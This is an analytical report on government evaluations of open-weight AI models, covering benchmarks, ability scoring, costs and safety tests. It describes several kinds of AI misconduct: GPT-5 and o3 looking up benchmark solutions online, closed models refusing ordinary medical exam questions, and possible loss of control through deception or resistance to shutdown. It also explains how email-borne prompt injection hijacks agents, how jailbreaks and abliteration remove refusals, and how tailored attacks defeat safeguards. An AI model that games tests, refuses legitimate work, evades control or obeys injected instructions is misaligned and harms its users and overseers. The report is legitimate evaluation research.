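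SWE-Bench Verified tests similar skills on 489 public problems from well-known software projects. V4 Pro came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on that benchmark but trailed it by 34 points on PortBench. CAISI notes that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro looks about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. On CAISI's suite, it performs more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

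One explanation is that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on SWE-Bench questions or very similar ones. This is less convincing because GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4 Pro. If DeepSeek had gained an unusual advantage from public questions, V4 Pro should have done better on SWE-Bench than an American model with a similar PortBench score. V4 Pro also trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on the hacking benchmark, even though that benchmark's questions are public. PortBench may be harder, with more room for a strong model to pull ahead. Both developers could also have trained heavily on problems like those in SWE-Bench.

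Public questions can also inflate American models' scores. According to NIST, CAISI examined records of earlier tests and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task in the hacking benchmark Cybench by looking up a solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had done so. CAISI found no such cases among the DeepSeek models it checked.

Hartford objected in 2025 that nobody else could reproduce or verify CAISI's private benchmarks. For V4 Pro, CAISI partly addressed this by committing to the whole suite beforehand rather than picking benchmarks after seeing the results. That rules out one kind of bias, although publishing a dated list before each evaluation would let outsiders confirm it. It doesn't show that the PortBench tasks are fair or free of errors. CAISI later gave V4 Pro's PortBench score a margin of 5.4 points, the widest in its comparison of the two models' capability scores,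 which may mean that the benchmark has few tasks. In May CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but as of December 2026 none appears on NIST's list of the centre's publications.

Outsiders can check the ARC-AGI-2 results a little better. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, owns this test of abstract reasoning and publishes its own scores. A reader comment on *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, lists the foundation's scores as about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, compared with 63% and 79% from CAISI. CAISI averages results across tasks and the foundation does not, which may explain the difference. Both American models score about six points lower in CAISI's results, so the gap between them hardly changes.

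CAISI also calls ARC-AGI-2 uncontaminated, which is too strong because the questions are only "semi-private", meaning that some outside parties may have seen them. *How far behind are open models?* points out that testers send the questions to closed models through the developers' own services, but to open models through independent hosts. If any questions have leaked into training data, the closed models are more likely to have benefited.

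### Running the downloaded weights

CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. It followed DeepSeek's recommendations for the system prompt, how much text the model could handle and how randomly the model chose words. CAISI also allowed maximum reasoning. Evaluators of closed models make fewer of these choices because the developer runs the servers.

The choices matter because the same weights can give different answers on different machines. Chips round the results of their calculations, and two chips or two programs may round differently. This usually has no effect, but when two possible next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word. Storing the weights at lower precision makes the rounding coarser.

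Faulty software can distort results more. Willison describes a company hosting gpt-oss with outdated software that ran every request at the medium reasoning setting, even when customers asked for more. Durner cites measurements in which gpt-oss-120b scored 6.3 percentage points lower on GPQA-Diamond through Amazon's Bedrock service than through the leading host. That is about the same as the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers bugs and instability at hosting companies the biggest source of errors in evaluations.

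To look for such faults, CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and got the score DeepSeek had published. This would catch a badly damaged copy of the model or a wrong reasoning setting. It is a much weaker check on PortBench or the hacking test, where the model works through a long series of commands and software has to interpret each one correctly. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores for agent tasks would have been a better check on the results where V4 Pro did worst.

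Precision mattered again when CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. CAISI tested a version that stores each weight in 8 bits rather than the original 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). It reproduced two of Z.ai's scores to check that the compression had not noticeably reduced quality. Some hosts compress the model further. In *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, collectgarbage found that GLM-5.2 used 6% more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per problem when hosts ran it in 4 bits, and that it sometimes kept writing until it hit the limit. CAISI's scores may therefore overstate how well the model performs for customers of those hosts.

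Even the wording of the prompt can matter. When CAISI left out an answer format that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10%.

In March 2026, the month before it tested V4 Pro, CAISI looked for companies to host models. Hansen reported for MeriTalk that NIST had published a "sources sought" notice, a survey of possible suppliers before a request for bids. NIST wanted companies that could quickly set up newly released open-weight models, check that they ran accurately, handle sudden increases in demand and keep no data from the tests. It expected to award a contract by the end of June, when the third quarter of the fiscal year ended. CAISI still ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers.

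A contractor could save CAISI days of work whenever a large model comes out. The contractor could also introduce the faults described above, which is presumably why NIST asked for validated results. The condition on data protects benchmarks like PortBench, because a host that kept the prompts would have a copy of the private questions.

### Budgets and scaffolds

CAISI ran the agent tests in a simple scaffold from Inspect, an open-source evaluation toolkit, and gave every model the same budget of 1 million weighted tokens for each PortBench or hacking task and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. An agent rereads most of its earlier work at every step, so counting all input equally would use up the budget quickly. CAISI instead counts each output token in full, each unique input token at 23%, and each token of total input, including rereading, at 2%. An agent that wrote 200,000 tokens and read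 500,000 unique ones, or 10 million counting rereading, would use 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000 weighted tokens, slightly over the SWE-Bench limit.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that a simple scaffold with a fixed budget hides what current models can do. Developers train their models to work in fuller coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. Brand and Lambert point out that benchmarks with this setup make porting applications look impossible, although a million-line change had already ported Bun, a large programming tool, from one language to another.

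CAISI uses identical scaffolds and budgets so that models' results can be compared, and it states that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. This approach makes sense for ranking models, but not if a government wants to know the most that people could do with V4 Pro. Identical conditions may also favor stronger models. Epoch AI found that scaffolds make the largest difference to weaker models, so a basic scaffold could make the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 look larger than it is in practice.

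### From test scores to a single ability score

CAISI combines the benchmarks with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The AI models are the test-takers and the benchmark tasks are the questions. CAISI uses the simplest version, which gives each model i one ability, θᵢ, and each task j one difficulty, δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

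pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

This is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The chance rises towards 100% for more able models and falls towards zero for harder tasks. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best match the recorded successes and failures.

The method can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. For example, if a 2024 model was tested on an old benchmark and V4 Pro on a new one, the scores of several models tested on both show how much harder the new one is. CAISI fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks, more than the nine benchmarks in the table.

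The scores are easiest to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this statistical model, the odds are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two AI models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

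GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points. The odds ratio is 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance.

Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so GPT-5.5 should score less than 93% on a benchmark where V4 Pro scores 50%. Suppose V4 Pro has a 95% chance on a third of the tasks, 50% on another third and 5% on the rest, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds, GPT-5.5 would have chances of about 99.6%, 93% and 43%, for an average of 79%. The gap is 29 points instead of 43 because both models solve most of the easy tasks and GPT-5.5 still fails many of the hard ones. On PortBench, V4 Pro actually scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

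A more serious limitation is that each model gets a single ability score for all tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 999, which implies about three times V4 Pro's odds of success on every task. Yet V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks (FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests). V4 Pro is better described as roughly level with Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics and well behind it in hacking, porting software and abstract reasoning. Lambert (2026) similarly argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number hides which abilities the models have.

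*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the standard tools for item response theory suit AI benchmarks. The tools come from human testing, where many people answer relatively few questions. AI benchmarks usually have few models and far more questions, and the models' abilities may cluster rather than spread out evenly. CAISI's 35 models fit that description. CAISI has some protection because it uses a simple version of the method that estimates only one number per task. It says it chose this version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. It is also unclear how CAISI handles PortBench's partial scores in a statistical model designed for right and wrong answers. A fuller account of the method, promised in May, was not on NIST's list in December either.

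### The weight of each benchmark

CAISI weights the five domains equally, and weights the benchmarks equally within each domain. Based on only the nine benchmarks in the table, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test each make up a fifth of the total because each is the only one in its domain. PortBench makes up a tenth, and each mathematics test makes up a fifteenth. V4 Pro did worst on ARC-AGI-2, the hacking test and PortBench, which together make up half of the total.

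Brand and Lambert attributed V4 Pro's low overall score to the same three benchmarks. They also pointed out that CAISI had run only part of the hacking test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest using item response theory. The 32% in the table is therefore partly a prediction.

Weighting domains equally is a reasonable default, because weighting every question equally would let the largest benchmarks dominate. The three benchmarks also provide most of the information about the strongest models. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one mathematics test and 99% on another, and a test cannot measure how far ahead a model is when the model gets nearly every question right. Still, a user who needs a model for science or mathematics would be right to ignore most of the 460-point gap. CAISI could show how much the weights matter by publishing the overall scores recalculated with each domain left out in turn.

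### What the same work costs

CAISI also compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither much worse on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. In 2025, CAISI had found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance, so the cost advantage had moved to DeepSeek.

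V4 Pro's list price for new input was $1.74 per million tokens, more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's $0.75. Its output was cheaper, at $3.48 against $4.50, and input stored from an earlier step cost about a fifth as much as OpenAI's. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so CAISI compared the full cost of tasks that both models solved. The comparison leaves out the cost of failed attempts. It also uses DeepSeek's own prices, while someone who downloads the weights and runs the model pays for hardware and electricity instead.

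### How CAISI arrives at eight months

CAISI's best-known finding is that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (the most capable models available). CAISI based this partly on V4 Pro performing about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. It also drew one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, and found that the American line was generally about eight months ahead.

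The GLM-5.2 report explains how CAISI draws the lines. CAISI counts a model as a frontier model if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. It then fits a straight line to each country's frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. A shaded band around each line shows which other straight lines also fit the data. The band does not account for the possibility that progress follows a curve, or that different benchmarks would have produced different scores.

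The second possibility matters more than the margin of error on V4 Pro's score. If GPT-5 scored about 800 points in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 in April 2026, the American frontier rose by roughly 54 points a month. V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error then equals only about two weeks of progress, while changing the benchmarks can move the estimate by months.

CAISI next measured Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. CAISI plotted the model's overall score on a chart but did not print the number. It published the findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), two weeks before the White House finished its testing framework, so the pause reported in June did not delay publication until the framework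 was ready.

GLM-5.2's scores are close to V4 Pro's, although the estimated lag fell from eight months to six. The two models scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they share, and GLM-5.2 was slightly behind on PortBench, with 41.7% against 43.8%. The exception is the hacking test, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. Between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, and added a new hacking benchmark. These changes probably explain part of the two-month difference. CAISI gives no reason for dropping ARC-AGI-2, and its GLM-5.2 report does not repeat the statement about committing to the suite in advance.

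### Why other estimates differ

DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the leading models, according to ChinaTalk. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a similar average lag since January 2026 for open-weight models in general. They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which also applies item response theory to many benchmarks. Epoch AI separately found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

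The choice between public and private questions explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. The lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the low end of the private range. According to the paper, testers often run private benchmarks through outside hosts, whose faults could make open models look worse. CAISI ran the weights itself and still found a long lag, so poor hosting probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

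Another cause is that developers release models at intervals, and an open-weight model usually scores between two earlier closed ones. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can measure the lag from the closed model just above, from the one just below, or between fitted trend lines. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind counting from GPT-5, and five counting from Gemini 3 Pro. Its margin of error runs from 148.4, below GPT-5's score, to 159.3, above GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

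Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further, concluding that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported. It put Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. That figure measures performance rather than time, so it can be consistent with a lag of several months, because developers may need months to gain a few points near the top of a benchmark. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three points on SMT 2025 and by 34 on PortBench, so an index built mainly from tests like SMT 2025 would show the two models almost level.

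## GLM-5.2: tests of refusals and of resistance to hijacking

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro in May covered only ability and cost. When CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 two months later, it also tested whether the model refuses dangerous requests and whether an outsider can take control of an agent that runs on it. Z.ai had published no results on either question. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights.

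### How the hijacking test works

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, tells the agent to send the employee's files to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the stranger has hijacked it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that agents are vulnerable to this because the model generally receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single input. The model has to work out which sentences are instructions to follow and which are only part of an email.

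CAISI built a private benchmark, HijackEval, to test resistance to hijacking. The model works as an agent in a simulated office, with tools for handling invented emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI plants attacks in that material and checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's task, in full or in part.

CAISI began with 31 attacks that are publicly available online. It used four attacker tasks and delivered each by email, calendar event and document, for 12 combinations. For every model and combination, it picked the attack that worked best on a set of practice scenarios and then measured that attack on new ones. A real attacker might rehearse the same way. Using new scenarios also prevents an attack from scoring high just because it happened to suit the practice set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

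CAISI then ran an automated search for attacks tailored to each model, repeating the search five times per model. The search tried one candidate attack after another, and CAISI tracked the success rate of the best one so far. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones.

### How much the hijacking results prove

GLM-5.2's perfect record against public attacks is weak evidence that it resists hijacking, because developers can train their models to resist attacks that are already known. In earlier CAISI experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. The security company Gray Swan later ran a public contest in which more than 400 people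 made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the participants hijacked every model at least once.

A model is also more likely to score zero on a test with fewer scenarios. Even with 100 scenarios, a model against which 3% of attacks succeed would have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Someone who sent that model 25 hostile emails would have about a 53% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97²⁵), if the attempts were independent. In an actual test, CAISI repeated five attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

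The tailored attacks are better evidence, but CAISI used only one attacker task and one way of delivering it. In its earlier experiments, success rates varied widely between tasks, so a different task might have produced a different ranking of the models. CAISI is suitably cautious in concluding that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

The automated attacker can itself bias the results. Gray Swan used one to test another model, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns readers to be careful when comparing models, partly because Gray Swan had trained its attacker against Claude models. Such an attacker may be unusually good at hijacking Claude. CAISI does not state which models it used while developing its attacker. If they were mostly American, the test could overstate GLM-5.2's relative resistance to hijacking.

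Even so, the result is encouraging for open-weight models. In 2025 NIST reported that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents in NIST's simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The two evaluations compared different models, so they can't show how much of the gap has closed, but GLM-5.2's result is at least evidence that a Chinese open-weight model need not be easy to hijack.

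### Openly malicious hacking requests

For the refusal tests, CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests for help with hacking. They covered activities such as attack planning, sabotage and getting past common defences. Security professionals ask for help with many of the same things, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose.

A second AI model judged whether each answer complied fully. CAISI also measured how detailed each answer was by counting how many keywords it contained from a list written for that question. Measuring detail matters most for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. A jailbroken model may agree to help and then say nothing useful, which a count of refusals would miss. CAISI ran the requests without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model.

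GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The best jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed. DeepSeek's R1-0528 did far worse in the 2025 evaluation. NIST found that it responded to 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

However, CAISI used only public jailbreaks here and developed no tailored ones, although its own hijacking experiments had shown how misleading a test with known attacks can be. GLM-5.2's refusals may be easier to get past than the results suggest. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, and tested a different model, but a tailored test of GLM-5.2 would still have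 been worth running.

### Exploit development

GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when the request had no openly malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it refused or was blocked, up to a limit of 300, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

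The model seems to react more to a stated bad intention than to the activity itself. That makes its refusals easy to avoid, since criminals have no reason to state their intentions. A company that read only the result for the 30 malicious requests would greatly overestimate how well the model refuses harmful requests.

The UK AI Security Institute also reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards hardly interfered with its hacking tests on recent open-weight models. V4 Pro refused a few tasks but complied after a small number of repeat attempts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the non-profit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI's finding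 that the model refused most malicious requests, because SaferAI's tasks may have stated no intent to do harm, as in ExploitBench.

### Sensitive biology questions

CAISI used a private set of sensitive biology questions and scored the answers for compliance and detail, again with and without public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 answered fewer questions than the other Chinese models, but far more than the American models, and in more detail. As with hacking, jailbreaks often reduced the detail in its answers.

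CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that invented a laboratory procedure could score the same as one that gave a working one. GLM-5.2 probably isn't inventing most of its answers, because it scored 91% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But multiple-choice questions are a weak test of whether its advice would help someone in a laboratory.

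It also matters what CAISI counts as "sensitive", which the report does not define. It does not give the number of questions either. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, offer a useful contrast. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and their benchmark divides 542 questions written by specialists into three groups:

- 249 questions concern the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse to answer these for general users.
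- 149 concern research that has legitimate uses but could also be misused. Models should answer these only for verified scientists.
- 144 are harmless, although some come close to dangerous subjects. Models should always answer them.

GLM-5.2's results would be alarming if most of CAISI's questions belonged to the catastrophic group, and less alarming if most were about research that a verified scientist may need to discuss. Open-weight developers also have difficulty applying this distinction. The operator of a closed model can check a scientist's identity and allow more answers, but a developer that publishes weights has to train the model to follow one policy for everyone who downloads it.

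### The cost of refusing too much

In CAISI's refusal tests, a lower compliance rate is always better. A model that refused every question about biology or computer security would get a perfect score, and CAISI ran no matching set of harmless requests to detect this. Marshall and colleagues avoid the problem by also scoring models on harmless questions.

CAISI counts willingness to work on exploits as a weakness in GLM-5.2's safeguards, but that willingness made the model useful to Hugging Face in its investigation of the July break-in. Closed models' guardrails had blocked the company's requests containing real attack code. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

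Closed models can also refuse requests that have nothing to do with an attack. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes refusals of ordinary medical exam questions and of standard cases of inherited metabolic disease. These are far from the dangerous topics that Anthropic says its biology classifier targets. The researchers could not tell whether that classifier or something else caused the refusals, because they could reach the model only through Anthropic's service. Fable 5 was not in CAISI's comparison, so this does not explain the American models' scores. It does show that a low compliance rate can come with refusals of harmless requests, which CAISI's tests would not detect.

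### Different safeguards for open and closed models

CAISI tested the closed models in two configurations. For the main ability tests, it used versions without the developers' system-level safeguards, so that classifiers would not lower the scores. For the hijacking and refusal tests, it used the publicly available versions, with those safeguards switched on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without adding any system-level safeguards, because they would run that way if someone simply downloaded and hosted them.

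| Test | American closed models | GLM-5.2 and other Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General and hacking ability | Trained-in refusals only | Trained-in refusals only |
| Hijacking and refusals | Trained-in refusals plus the developer's system-level safeguards | Trained-in refusals only |

In the hijacking and refusal tests, CAISI compared closed models with all their protections to GLM-5.2 without any. This comparison is fair for measuring what a member of the public will encounter, since a person who wants dangerous biological information can use a closed model or download GLM-5.2.

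The setup is a less fair comparison of how well the developers trained their models. When an American model fails to answer, the model itself may have refused, or a classifier may have stopped the request first. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on biology tasks, but the providers' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of the runs reached the stage where the agent itself could assess the task. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, makes the general point that refusal rates mix the provider's behaviour with safeguards added later. CAISI could have separated the models' own refusals from blocked requests by repeating its refusal tests on the closed models with their system-level safeguards off, as it had already done when testing ability.

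CAISI also did not test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service or another hosting company, and it warns that results there may differ, especially for safeguards and security. Few people can afford the hardware to run a large open-weight model, so most users probably go through a host, and CAISI's results may not apply to the service they use.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without extra protection, so its results can overstate the risk of hijacking and understate the risk of misuse. A company that uses the model as an office assistant wants to prevent hijacking and can add filters or limit what the agent may do without approval, so the hijacking score is close to the worst that a careful company should expect. Someone who wants help with an attack will add no protections and may remove existing ones, so the refusal scores show GLM-5.2 at its safest.

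The two configurations also make the ability scores easy to misread. CAISI measured Opus 4.8's hacking ability without system-level safeguards that the public version has, so ordinary customers may get less help with hacking than its score implies. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can use all the ability CAISI measured. The difference in how much hacking help the public can get from the two models may therefore be smaller than the difference in their scores.

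The hijacking and refusal comparisons included no American open-weight model, although NIST had included OpenAI's gpt-oss in the 2025 evaluation. Readers therefore can't tell whether GLM-5.2 answered more biology questions because of choices particular to Chinese developers or because open-weight models in general lack the extra layers of protection. The other Chinese models answered even more than GLM-5.2, which fits either explanation.

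### Risks outside the assessment

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's willingness to discuss sensitive biology but not its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The general science benchmarks include some biology, but none measures skill at dangerous work. That gap matters because the model's willingness to answer is a minor problem if it can offer little beyond what a textbook contains, but a very serious one if it can guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work. CAISI's mandate also covers chemical weapons, but the report contains no test of refusals or dangerous ability in chemistry.

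The assessment does not test whether the model would escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators, resisting shutdown or copying itself to another machine. Hijacking is a different problem, because a hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions. Loss of control would be harder to deal with in an open-weight model, since nobody can switch off every copy.

CAISI describes no safeguard or hijacking test in a language other than English. The only multilingual benchmark it mentions is MMMLU, an older knowledge test used in the statistical comparison of models' general ability. This omission is surprising because GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that people download all over the world. Refusals trained mainly in one or two languages may work less well in others, and CAISI could easily have translated its 30 hacking requests.

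Every hacking request in the refusal test was also a single message. Real users can rephrase a request or spread it over a long conversation, and the test did not measure how often GLM-5.2 keeps refusing when they do.

CAISI also left out political content, which it had tested in DeepSeek's models in 2025, and did not look for hidden backdoors. Both subjects fall under its mandate to assess adversaries' systems, and having the weights makes backdoors easier to search for. The scope may be narrower simply because CAISI worked quickly, but a company should not be reassured by the lack of findings on these subjects.

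### The untested version without refusals

The most important limit, which CAISI states itself, is that it tested every model with its trained-in refusals in place and examined no copy of GLM-5.2 from which someone had removed them. People can remove refusals by retraining the model or by abliteration, which alters the weights to suppress them. CAISI therefore describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2. The results measure misuse through prompts alone, and changing the weights can only make misuse easier.

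GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious hacking requests, which is useful to a business that doesn't want its chatbot to help a customer break the law, and may put off casual abusers. These refusals offer little protection against a determined criminal who has the weights and can remove them. Removing the refusals would change much less on the ten ExploitBench tasks, where the model never refused. In biology, an altered copy would presumably answer most of the questions that the original refused, so the real difference between GLM-5.2 and the closed American models is probably larger than CAISI's results show.

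CAISI could have altered the copy on its own servers and tested that. It would have needed to measure the altered model's abilities as well as how many questions it answers, because changing the weights can damage those abilities. A model that answers everything but gets the biology wrong is less dangerous than one that gets it right. Alteration might also weaken resistance to hijacking, which would matter to companies that install a modified version for a harmless reason, such as better performance in their own language.

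## Tests of models altered after release: gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it trained a copy of the model to stop refusing requests and to get better at biology. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored about zero because it always refused to answer. The copy scored higher than human specialists, who scored about 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

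A test of the released version would have recorded only the zero, but someone with the skill to retrain the model could get much closer to the higher score. CAISI tested no altered version of GLM-5.2, so its refusal results have the same limitation.

### What a test of an altered model must specify

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A test is therefore useful only if it states how skilled the person altering the model is, what data they have, how much computing they can pay for and what they want the model to do.

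The goal matters because removing refusals is much easier than teaching new skills. A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous procedure may still have learned it well, in which case the attacker only has to remove the refusals. If it hasn't, the attacker has to find material on the procedure and train the model on it.

The gpt-oss study and *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered training data that also appeared in August 2025, made very different assumptions:

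| | gpt-oss study | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | End refusals, then raise ability in biology and hacking as far as possible | Teach the model biology that its developers had withheld |
| Skill | Experts using OpenAI's best training methods | Researchers using standard training methods |
| Data | Specialist biology material and 264 hacking challenges | 305 million tokens of biology text |
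| Computing | A seven-figure budget in dollars | About 17 hours on two processors |
| What the test measured | The highest ability the model reached | How much training the protection withstood |

Narrow assumptions about attackers can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a way to protect a small, safety-critical part of a model while leaving the rest open to retraining. Its tests exclude attackers who remove, replace or separately retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary retraining. That may be reasonable if the provider keeps control of the protected part, but it would be a poor assumption for a model whose weights are all public.

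### How OpenAI altered gpt-oss

OpenAI imagined an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train one much further. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities, as measured by benchmarks such as GPQA.

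For biology, OpenAI also trained the model on specialist material and taught it to search the web. It then compared the altered model with its own closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology benchmarks and trailed it on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. It remained worse than specialists at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than R1-0528 with web access.

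Training for hacking achieved much less. OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five cyber ranges (simulated computer networks), every model scored zero unless it received hints.

The difference between the biology and hacking results is useful for anyone planning a cheaper test. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and adding web search. In hacking, gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks, and web search rarely helped. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches.

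OpenAI also considered an attacker who keeps trying, and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

### How far to trust the result

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to release the model, and the results contributed to that decision. It also chose most of the benchmarks and set the danger level. Its main reassurance was that the altered gpt-oss performed below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. But it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry, so the margin below High may have been small.

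Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because OpenAI described its training only in outline and kept the altered weights private. SecureBio's tests provide a partial check, but they used a model that OpenAI had prepared.

The maximum capability of an altered gpt-oss could be higher than OpenAI found. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly little training data and simple scaffolds. They also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training gpt-oss. Even so, OpenAI tried much harder than most evaluators do, and several other methods each raised the hacking scores by four percentage points at most.

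The hacking result is now out of date. OpenAI found that gpt-oss was held back by general weaknesses as an agent, which developers have since reduced. By July 2026, CAISI had judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February that year. The gpt-oss study doesn't show whether the same training would achieve much more on a model like GLM-5.2, or very little because the model has already learned most of what such training teaches.

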